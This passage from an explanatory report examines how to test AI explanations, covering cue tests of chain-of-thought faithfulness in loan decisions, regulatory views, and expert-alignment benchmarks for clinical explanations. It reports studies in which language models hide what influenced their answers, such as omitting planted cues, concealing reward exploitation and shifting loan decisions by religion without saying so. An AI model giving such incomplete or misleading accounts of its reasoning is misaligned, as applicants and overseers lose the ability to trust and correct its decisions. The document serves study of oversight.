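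Changing a value inside the model can provide some of the missing evidence. If the model first calculates how unusual an order is, as the explanation claims, an intermediate value should represent this. The tester runs the model on a patient with an ordinary order, copies that value, and inserts it while the model is processing the patient from 03:10. If the explanation is right, the score should fall to roughly what it would be for an ordinary order. If the score doesn't change, either the explanation identifies the wrong value or the model doesn't use the step it describes.

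A successful intervention shows that the value affects the score in the cases tested, but it doesn't rule out other influences. The model may carry the same information by another route, in which case an important value can look irrelevant when the tester changes it alone. The inserted value may also not fit with the others at that point in the calculation, which is the same problem as testing with impossible applicants. It is therefore safer to repeat the intervention on many patients and to check the model's ordinary behaviour as well. Randomising the weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, tests whether an explanation depends on the model, but not whether the model follows the steps the explanation describes.

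How much this can add in 2026 depends on the system. A traditional scorecard needs no such experiment, because anyone allowed to read it can check an explanation against it exactly. Many credit models combine hundreds of decision trees. Their developers can trace each applicant's path through every tree, but the full trace is too long to put in a notice. It is hard to find a short summary that is still accurate, and the behavioural tests are the natural way to check one.

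Interventions could reveal much more about neural networks and language models, but they require access to the weights and intermediate values. A hospital or bank that rents a model through a vendor's interface generally sees only its inputs and outputs. The vendor could run the experiments, but the customer would have to trust the vendor's account unless an outside auditor also had access.

The published tests closest to lending use a model's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings. FinRegLab judged the tools it tested by the models' predictions, and the framework of Shanklin and colleagues covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. Such tests are enough to check the claims in a loan notice, but not the step-by-step explanations that language models now routinely give for their own answers.

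## Testing explanations written by language models

Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's whole file and asks it to approve or refuse the loan, with reasons. The model generates both the decision and the reasons by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Nothing about this process ensures that the reasons describe how the model reached its decision.

If a model writes its reasons after making a decision, those reasons can't have influenced the decision. Reasoning models write out a long passage of working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. That passage becomes part of the input from which the model predicts its answer, so it can affect the decision. But it may still leave out factors that shaped what the model wrote in it.

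*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warned in 2020 that an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and researchers have since found such explanations on ordinary questions. A model may say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, say yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, and give a sensible-looking argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies like this on standard benchmarks and reports that reasoning models are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

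### The cue test

Contradictions show that something is wrong but not what influenced the answer. The standard test therefore plants an influence that the tester already knows about:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue favours.
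4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

The third step matters because a model that ignored the cue has no influence to report.

In an invented example, a lender takes 200 applications that its language model approves and adds a line to each file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model now refuses 40 of them. Ten of those 40 explanations mention the manager, and so do 26 of the 160 explanations for applications that the model still approves. The same results produce three quite different percentages:

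| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed decisions whose explanation mentions the cue | 10 / 40 | 25% |
| All decisions whose explanation mentions the cue | 36 / 200 | 18% |
| All decisions that changed without a mention of the cue | 30 / 200 | 15% |

A language model's decisions also vary from run to run. If the lender reran the original files unchanged and the model refused eight of them, then about eight of the 40 refusals may have nothing to do with the manager. If all eight are among the 30 refusals whose explanations don't mention the manager, the true rate of acknowledgement is 10 out of 32, or 31%.

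A rate of 25% applies only to this cue. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's stated reasons are true, because the other reasons in the explanations remain untested.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. In one version, they gave models solved examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position, and the models picked up the pattern. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed such a bias, only one mentioned it.

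In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When further training taught models to exploit cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of cue on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each cue in turn. Every cue favoured a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. The model's explanation acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models least often acknowledged a cue telling them that they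 had chosen the suggested answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%), and most often acknowledged one that claimed to come from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, though they look much better. Both experiments tested DeepSeek-R1, whose acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

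The rate of acknowledgement can vary greatly with how acknowledgement is defined. For the professor cue, Young reports a rate of 97.3% with a method that searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models. The rate was 53.9% when another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor. An explanation can name the professor and then claim to reach the same answer on other grounds. Anyone quoting a rate of acknowledgement should say whether they count such explanations.

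For a refused applicant, it matters even more which text the tester reads. In Young's experiment, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning passages and none of its final answers. Part of this gap may be because final answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short and keyword searches are imprecise. Even so, a company that sends its customers only the final text cannot judge that explanation by testing the model's reasoning.

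### Cues inside documents

A lender's model would often find its cues in emails and other documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue revealed the user's preference. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of their email. It either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material.

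Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference.

These gaps may partly reflect weaker influence. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers that took a stance matched the preference, and the rate was lowest when the model had to infer the preference from a tool result. With two sides to choose from, some answers would match by coincidence, and in those cases there would be no influence to disclose. The finding is still a good reason to plant cues in the documents that a deployed model will read, as well as in its instructions.

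### Asking the model to disclose its influences

One apparent remedy is to tell the model to report any cues. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this on 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without special instructions, the models' explanations mentioned the cue in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Those trials include ones where the cue had no effect, so the 20.7% corresponds to the 18% in the invented example, not the 25%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference.

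When Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them, the rate at which they acknowledged hints rose to 100%. But they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, and in a separate comparison their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint", so a response stating that there were no hints might have counted as a report of one. The 100% and 68.2% figures may therefore be too high.

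Mehta asked the models a follow-up question about whether they had noticed any hints, and they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them, but the evidence doesn't establish a choice. The question was leading, and the model could reread the hint in the conversation before answering. A yes therefore shows that the model could find the hint, but not that the hint had influenced its first answer.

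### Loan decisions without a planted cue

A lender can learn little from cue tests about influences that nobody thought to plant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for these influences. A language model reads some applications, suggests factors that might affect the decision, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. The researchers then compare the decisions and check whether the explanations cite that factor. They tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions.

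One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, and neither of its explanations cited religion. The explanation for the refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as too great a concern, while the explanation for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit.

A single pair like this could be random variation, so the researchers compared the number of changes in each direction, which should be about equal if the changes are random. For example, if 190 of 2,500 pairs led to approval only for the minority religion and 98 only for the majority religion, the difference would be 92 pairs, or 3.7 percentage points. They found an effect of this size in favour of minority religions for Claude Sonnet 4. When its decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the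 time. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in formal language 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, also mostly without citing the tone.

The researchers checked the method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain factors. They detected 34 of 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 that the model disclosed. However, they report a factor only if at most 30% of the relevant explanations cite it. Their results would therefore leave out a factor that 40% of explanations cite, although its omission from the other 60% would be a serious problem for the applicants concerned.

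The results also describe groups of decisions, so they can't show which of the 190 applicants were approved because of religion. To investigate one refusal, a lender could run both versions of that applicant's file through the model many times and compare the refusal rates.

### Incomplete reasoning that still matters

An explanation that omits a cue may still be accurate about other things. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because any readable account of a model's computation must leave something out. They replaced the reasoning in explanations that had failed a cue test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so those answers had depended on the written reasoning.

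They also measured how much of a cue's influence passes through the reasoning. Here *p* is the probability of the answer that the cue favours:

direct effect = *p*(cue, original reasoning) − *p*(no cue, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no cue, new reasoning) − *p*(no cue, original reasoning)

The "new reasoning" is what the model wrote when the cue was present. Suppose the lender's model has a 20% probability of refusing an applicant. Adding the manager's remark but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 35%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Leaving out the remark but inserting the new reasoning raises it from 20% to 55%, an indirect effect of 35 points. For the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects on every task and in every small model they tested, even where the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

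This is good evidence that written reasoning sometimes affects the model's answer, but weaker evidence that it adequately explains the answer. In the invented case, the new reasoning might mention only debt. Those remarks would help cause the refusal, but the applicant would never learn that the manager's opinion had prompted them.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled explanations repeatedly. With the professor cue, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They see this as a sign of incompleteness, since the model seems able to give a fuller account. But if each attempt had an independent 13% chance of a mention, the probability of at least one in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and an applicant normally receives only one explanation. The researchers reply that chance alone wouldn't explain why extra attempts hardly helped with other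 cues, but those cues could have a much lower chance of being mentioned on each attempt.

A model's written reasoning is most credible as an explanation when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model that adds up a year of spending from dozens of bank statements may need to write down subtotals. A tester can change one subtotal and see whether the final figure changes accordingly. But as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, even necessary reasoning may omit something the model used. The model might need the subtotals, for example, while the applicant's name also affects which payments it counts as regular spending.

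Incomplete reasoning is also more useful to an investigator than to an applicant. If a model writes that it is refusing a loan because the manager expects it to, the lender has a strong lead, but the lender learns very little from reasoning that doesn't mention the manager.

### The Dutch position on self-explanations

Under the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, a language model's explanation of its own output does not meet the GDPR's duty to explain. According to PPC Land, the authority's reason is that a language model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. In the draft's example, a model asked for the square root of 9 answers "3" and explains that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. This explanation is true and justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe how the system arrived at it.

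The example shows why a language model's explanation of its own decision can't be accepted without other evidence. The model's lack of access to its parameters is a weaker reason for doubt, because a statement such as "the missed payments led to the refusal" can be true even if its author has no such access. The lender can test the statement by removing the missed payments and rerunning the file. If the decision changes, that supports the statement, even though a language model suggested it.

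The draft therefore seems to mean that a company can't meet its duty merely by asking the model to explain its decision. This reading fits the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". Testing the model's statements may not be enough either, because the authority separately takes the view that no current technique sufficiently explains opaque models, which probably include most language models.

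Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, reply that the law generally doesn't demand perfect explainability. They suggest that a company can still describe the data it used, its policies, the model version, its validation and the opportunities for human review. These facts would be useful to a regulator and can support a general explanation of the system. But they would be the same for two applicants with opposite results, so explaining an individual decision still requires evidence about that decision.

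### Whether current methods can satisfy financial rules

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Guo, Wu and Yiu extend the objection to explanation methods in general. They argue that current methods can't satisfy the explanation requirements for financial systems based on language models, because exact SHAP calculations are infeasible, LIME is unstable, and models' written reasoning is unfaithful.

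The first premise is correct if every word-sized piece of text is a separate factor. The number of runs doubles with each added factor, so even a short document would need impossibly many. But a notice doesn't need to state how much each word contributed. A lender could group the file into eight factors, such as income and missed payments, and test all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Running each combination ten times to average out random variation would take 2,560 runs, which is a lot to do for every application but manageable for a disputed one. Grouping is harder when the file contains free text, because one sentence may reveal both an applicant's income and her nationality.

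The second premise is true of LIME, but it doesn't show that every explanation method is unstable.

Guo and colleagues support the third premise with the figure of 1 in 426 and the rate of less than 2% for models that exploited rewards. The older figure is a poor guide to current models, given Young's range of 39.7% to 89.9%. But the best model in that range still failed to acknowledge about one in ten influences, although the cues were conspicuous. The premise is sound if it means a lender can't rely on self-explanations alone. It doesn't rule out behavioural tests, which don't depend on the model's self-explanations.

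The conclusion also depends on the law, and Regulation B requires accurate reasons but not a full account of the computation. A lender might meet that standard by grouping factors and rerunning the model repeatedly, although nobody appears to have shown this for a language model that decides real loans. Guo and colleagues add that 72% of UK financial firms use AI and that US consumer credit exceeds $5 trillion. Neither figure measures how many credit decisions language models make, since lenders also use scorecards and other conventional models.

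Their argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a lender shouldn't let a language model make credit decisions before testing that particular system's explanations. They themselves propose limiting deployment to what current methods can explain, and they consider hybrid designs as a counterargument.

### Letting a simple rule decide

In one hybrid design, the language model only extracts facts from documents and a simple rule makes the decision. Suppose the rule refuses anyone with less than €300 left each month after regular spending. The model reads an applicant's bank statements and extracts an income of €2,400 and regular spending of €2,170. The surplus is €230, so the rule refuses the loan. The explanation can state the figures and the threshold, and anyone can check that they produce the refusal.

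The applicant may then notice that the spending includes a single car repair of €120. Without it, her surplus is €350 and she qualifies for the loan under the rule. She couldn't have found this mistake if the model had written only that her finances were "insufficiently stable".

The design moves the difficulty to the extraction step. The model could classify payments differently depending on the applicant's name, and the explanation of the rule wouldn't show this. But the lender can change the name and compare the extracted figures, and a person can check the figures against the statements. The design works less well if the model has to supply a judgement such as "employment stability: low", because the rule then depends on another unexplained output.

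Young describes an earlier method that translates a question into computer code and runs the code to get the answer. This makes the reasoning checkable but doesn't suit open-ended questions. Some decisions don't reduce to a rule, so the method suits setting a credit limit better than assessing a business plan.

### Checking the text against the evidence or the model

In a different hybrid, a conventional model makes the decision and a language model only puts the reasons into words. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for detecting AI-generated text. A model made of decision trees scores 22 features of a text, and a version of SHAP calculates how much each contributed to the result. A language model then writes a short explanation from the features and the largest contributions.

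The researchers had two other language models check 500 of these explanations against the supplied evidence. The first rated 98.6% of them faithful. The second rated 94.5% faithful, but 46 of its responses were unusable. The two models seldom rated the same explanations unfaithful, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.103, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The first model, which gave the higher rating, came from the same family as the model that wrote the explanations.

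These percentages measure only whether the text matches the list of contributions. This check can catch invented reasons or reversed directions, but if SHAP had wrongly identified punctuation as the detector's main factor, a text that repeated the error would still pass. The researchers did confirm that the contributions added up almost exactly to the detector's score. But a list can have the correct total and still not answer the reader's question, as the loan example with the joint penalty showed, so the list needs its own behavioural tests.

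When a language model both makes and explains a decision, there is no such list, and checking the explanation only against the applicant's file can miss a factor that influenced the decision. Claude Sonnet 4's two explanations could pass that check because both cited a debt-to-income ratio that was in the application. The researchers found the influence of religion only when they changed the sentence about it and ran the model again.

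## Testing an explanation against expert standards

An explanation can match the model on every test and still be useless to the professional who receives it. In the invented sepsis case, the doctor had no use for an explanation that gave only the hour when the blood test was ordered. Testing an explanation for expert alignment starts with finding out what specialists look for.

### What clinicians say they need

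For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm warning that a patient they weren't worried about was close to cardiac arrest. The emergency staff imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

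The clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which factors had produced the output, especially when it conflicted with their judgement, and they expected those factors to fit evidence-based practice. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They would tolerate a model that was sometimes wrong if they could see why. One senior emergency doctor said staff would be "nervous" if the model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why.

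Some popular kinds of explanation didn't suit intensive care staff. Examples of similar past patients might help with a difficult diagnosis, but not in an emergency. The researchers concluded that counterfactuals would also overload staff who have very little time to act. A refused loan applicant, however, may find counterfactuals the most useful kind of explanation.

Tonekaboni and colleagues propose judging clinical explanations by whether they suit the task, whether they help the clinician decide what to do next, and whether they change when the prediction changes but stay the same when only the model's design changes. The first criterion can conflict with completeness. In their example, highlighting a patient's age is pointless if the doctor would do the same for a patient of any age, even if age matters to the model. A US lender that left out a principal factor for a similar reason would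 violate Regulation B.

This was a small study at one hospital, and most participants already knew about clinical machine learning. They also described what they would want from imaginary tools, which may differ from what they would use on a busy ward.

Some of the information clinicians want isn't in the prediction model. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) adds material from authoritative medical sources to predictions about type 2 diabetes, including knowledge the model doesn't use. This could help a doctor interpret a risk score, but the display needs to separate the medical background from the explanation of how the model produced the score. Otherwise, a doctor could easily mistake the background for that explanation.

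### The FDA's independent-review criterion

A professional's ability to check software's recommendations can affect whether US law regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The fourth criterion is that it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

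The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued earlier that month. To meet Criterion 4, it recommends that the software or its labelling should:

- state the purpose, the intended users and the patients it is for
- identify the inputs, why they are relevant and what quality of data they require
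- describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and on what data
- show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA also recommends putting the most important information first so that the professional isn't overloaded.

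One of its examples is a tool that suggests what to do after a routine mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose and users. It still fails Criterion 4 because the doctor can't see exactly which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developer validated it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A tool for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, passes because it shows the patient's age and average daily steps, explains how it analyses them, compares the patient with similar people, and warns the doctor if several days of data are missing.

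If software fails Criterion 4, the FDA regulates it as a device, but the failure doesn't make it illegal. The criterion is therefore a condition for an exemption, not a general standard for medical explanations.

No explanation could qualify the invented sepsis alert for this exemption. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, partly because a clinician has too little time to review the basis of an urgent alert. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and expects it to be worse under time pressure. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers time pressure under Criterion 3 but still does under Criterion 4.

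The criterion is whether a professional has the information needed to review the recommendation. The professional doesn't have to agree with it, which is sensible because a doctor who can see a bad reason can reject it. Under the guidance, the software should disclose the key variables, but the guidance doesn't describe a test of whether those variables influenced the output, so a developer could present a convincing but false list.

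The guidance comes closer to expert alignment in its requirements for inputs, whose relevance to patient care should be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts long-term heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test. The agency would still oversee the tool if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance.

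According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, the EU AI Act sets no technical requirements centred on clinicians' needs.

### Measuring alignment with the FIX benchmark

Asking specialists to mark every explanation is slow. Havaldar and colleagues mention an earlier study in which seven physicians annotated just 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to collect expert knowledge once and apply it to many explanations.

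*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) addresses explanations of images and other data with very many inputs. A feature attribution may give each pixel of a surgical image a score, but surgeons think about organs. FIX measures how well a method groups pixels, words or measurements into features that experts would recognise, using six tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

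For some tasks, experts supplied a rule for scoring a group. For others, they marked the correct groups on the data, and the score is the overlap with the best-matching marked group:

alignment of a group = inputs in both groups / inputs in either group

Each input then gets the average alignment of all the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does. The final score averages over all *d* inputs:

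FIXScore = (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*_d) / *d*

Here *A*ᵢ is the result for input *i*. Suppose a surgical image is divided into 160 squares. A surgeon marks 100 of them as the gallbladder, and a method selects a group of 80, including 60 that the surgeon marked. Together the two groups cover 120 squares, so the alignment is 60 / 120 = 0.5. The 80 selected squares get 0.5 each and the other 80 get zero, so the FIXScore is 0.25.

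Jin and colleagues found that commonly used methods scored poorly. But even a perfect score would show only that the method had found the organs, not that the model had used them to make its prediction. FIX also can't assess a written explanation, which has no ready-made groups of inputs.

### How T-FIX scores a written explanation

T-FIX, the later benchmark by Havaldar and colleagues, adapts the idea to text written by language models. It has seven tasks, including predicting from two hours of emergency department records whether a patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, evaluates each explanation in four stages:

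1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat the same point.
2. It drops claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims remain.
3. It groups the remaining claims by expert criterion. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It scores each group 1 for complete agreement with the criterion, 0.5 for partial agreement or 0 for none. Each claim receives the highest score among its groups, and the result is the average over all the original claims, with the dropped ones counting as zero.

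The third stage exists because specialists often combine facts. The SIRS checklist for inflammation, for instance, requires at least two abnormal signs, so a fever alone isn't enough. The researchers originally scored each claim separately and introduced groups after the experts objected.

Suppose a language model rates the patient in the invented sepsis case as high risk, and the record also gives his age as 71. Its explanation might contain these five claims:

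| Claim | Assessment | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| His temperature is 38.9°C | Meets the SIRS criterion together with the heart rate | 1 |
| His heart rate is 112 | Meets the SIRS criterion together with the temperature | 1 |
| He is elderly | True but vague, as the criterion specifies 65 or over | 0.5 |
| He looks distressed | The record contains no such observation | 0 |
| He came in on a Tuesday | True, but matches no criterion | 0 |

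The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

If the language model left out the last two claims, the score would rise to 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83. If it also left out his age, the score would rise to 1, although removing a true statement, unlike removing an invented observation, doesn't improve the explanation. T-FIX also doesn't penalise an explanation for omitting something important, because it averages only over the claims in the text, whereas FIX gives a zero to every input that no group covers. An explanation that cited his fever and heart rate but omitted a dangerously high lactate result could still get full marks.

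### Where the criteria come from

Ten specialists helped write the criteria: five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology. OpenAI's o3 model first searched the literature and drafted a list for each task, and the specialists then removed, added and revised items. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

This may mean the drafts were good, since much of the relevant knowledge is in published guidelines, or that people reviewing a competent draft tend to accept it without thinking of what is missing. Asking a separate group of specialists to write their own list before seeing the draft would help distinguish these explanations. The instructions for extending T-FIX to new fields make expert review optional. Without it, the score would measure agreement with a language model's summary of the literature.

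The nine sepsis criteria include an age of 65 or over, at least two SIRS signs, raised lactate and low blood pressure. Another is that staff gave antibiotics or took blood cultures within the first two hours, because this shows that they suspected a serious infection. Doctors can sensibly consider this, but the same kind of information made the older Michigan model look better than it was. An explanation citing the blood cultures could get full marks even if the doctor learned from it only what a colleague already suspected. The benchmark's definition of a high-risk patient also uses blood cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection, so this criterion partly repeats the definition of the correct answer.

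To check the scoring, six PhD students in machine learning reviewed 35 explanations, five for each task, with two students reviewing each explanation. The students had co-written the paper and been trained by the specialists. Counting partly correct results as half, they rated the evaluator 94% accurate at splitting claims, 87% at filtering and grouping, and 92% at judging alignment. They agreed only moderately with each other on the last two stages, with a kappa of about 0.40 (0.35 on sepsis). The check suggests that GPT-5-mini applies the criteria much as a trained non-specialist would, but it doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones.

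The specialists also reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and agreed with most of the scores. However, the heart specialists found a 30-year-old patient described as of "advanced age", and the sepsis specialists pointed out that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than any scoring system.

### Results for language models

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 cases per task, using four kinds of prompt with each model. They accessed the models in January 2026. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across all combinations of model and prompt.

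| Field | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmology | 0.537 | 0.907 |
| Psychology | 0.641 | 0.916 |
| Medicine (all three tasks) | 0.221 | 0.772 |
| Sepsis only | 0.300 | 0.562 |

Only one of the 24 combinations scored above 0.55 on sepsis. Asking a model to reason step by step, question itself or divide the problem into parts raised some scores and lowered others. More capable models released since then may do better.

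The low sepsis scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations were bad. All nine criteria describe signs of high risk, but half of the patients were not at high risk. A good explanation for one of these patients would cite normal lactate or a normal temperature. The scoring rules give zero to a claim that contradicts a criterion. In one published astronomy example, a statement that an object's brightness did *not* vary regularly got zero for this reason. A sound explanation of a low risk could therefore score very badly. Separate results for high-risk and low-risk patients would show how much this affected the scores.

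The researchers found no consistent link between alignment and accuracy. With the plainest prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 64.7% of the sepsis patients and had an alignment score of 0.355, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 58.8% but scored 0.562. The study had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 within a task, but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so it could have missed a weak link. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a model that predicts well will give reasons doctors recognise, or vice versa.

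### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the best-known case for showing a model's reasons to experts, the explanation accurately described the model, but the reasons looked wrong. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which learned rules people could read, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

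The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But if a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to admit, it would have sent home people who had been surviving because of intensive care.

Recognizing that the rule was dangerous took medical knowledge. Measuring accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the model would have scored well by predicting that the ones with asthma would live.

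The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

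Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up the contributions of individual factors and selected pairs of factors, and doctors can see each contribution as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these data. It also linked asthma to a lower risk, as well as chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because patients with those two conditions had also received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can delete or redraw the graphs for these factors.

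According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana now believes that the neural network of the 1990s had also learned the pattern for chest pain. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rule about it. Experts can object only to the reasons they see, so if a hospital reviewed explanations for a hundred pneumonia patients and none had asthma, the asthma pattern might never come up. This is a good reason to give clinicians what those in Toronto asked for, information about the factors that matter across all patients as well as those that matter for one.

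### Objections to using experts as the standard

Experts disagree about what an explanation should include. The T-FIX specialists reached a consensus on their criteria, but Havaldar and colleagues designed the lists so that other users could replace them. In the worked example, a doctor who didn't consider age important could remove that criterion, and the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 although the explanation hadn't changed. This flexibility is useful to a hospital with its own priorities, but it would also let a vendor try several lists and publish the best result. It would be safer to choose the list before scoring anything and to report separate scores where specialists disagree. An explanation shouldn't fail merely for citing a factor whose importance is disputed by competent doctors.

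The relevant expertise also depends on the decision. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the original pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, so "low risk because of asthma" is a reasonable explanation. The same explanation is dangerous for a doctor deciding on admission, who wants to know what would happen without that care.

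A more serious objection is that a model may be right for reasons experts don't know. A doctor asked to list the signs of serious illness might not mention the time of a blood test, which Agniel and colleagues found so predictive. Any score based on existing knowledge will give a real discovery the same zero as a fault in the data, and making models conform to that knowledge could prevent medicine from learning anything new.

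The best reply is that a low score should prompt further investigation. Researchers can test whether the unfamiliar factor still predicts the outcome at hospitals with different routines, and whether it has a plausible cause. Similarly, the FDA oversees software that uses inputs without established relevance but doesn't prohibit it. Until there is such evidence, it seems right to put the burden of proof on anyone relying on the unfamiliar factor when a mistake could kill someone, since the asthma rule could also have been mistaken for a discovery.

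The objection that explanations can be tuned to please experts is harder to answer. The second stage of T-FIX compares each claim with the patient's record and the prediction, but doesn't check whether the claim describes how the model made the prediction. An explanation of the invented alert that cited only the fever and the heart rate would score 1, even though the alert system ignores both.

Havaldar and colleagues suggest training language models to write explanations with strong expert alignment. If that training changed only the wording of the explanations, it would teach a model to leave out whatever specialists find strange. A language model with the asthma pattern might then explain a low risk by citing the patient's youth and normal breathing. Doctors would approve of that explanation, but it would omit the asthma, which is the reason they most needed to see.

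The score was not intended to replace tests of faithfulness, which the T-FIX paper calls necessary, so someone still has to carry out those tests. A hospital that wants better alignment should change the model first and then generate new explanations from it. Caruana recommends leaving suspicious factors in the model during training and editing their effects only after seeing what it has learned. This is probably because, if a developer removes asthma at the start, related factors such as other lung conditions may carry the same pattern in a form that is harder to spot.

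### When to blame the explanation and when to blame the model

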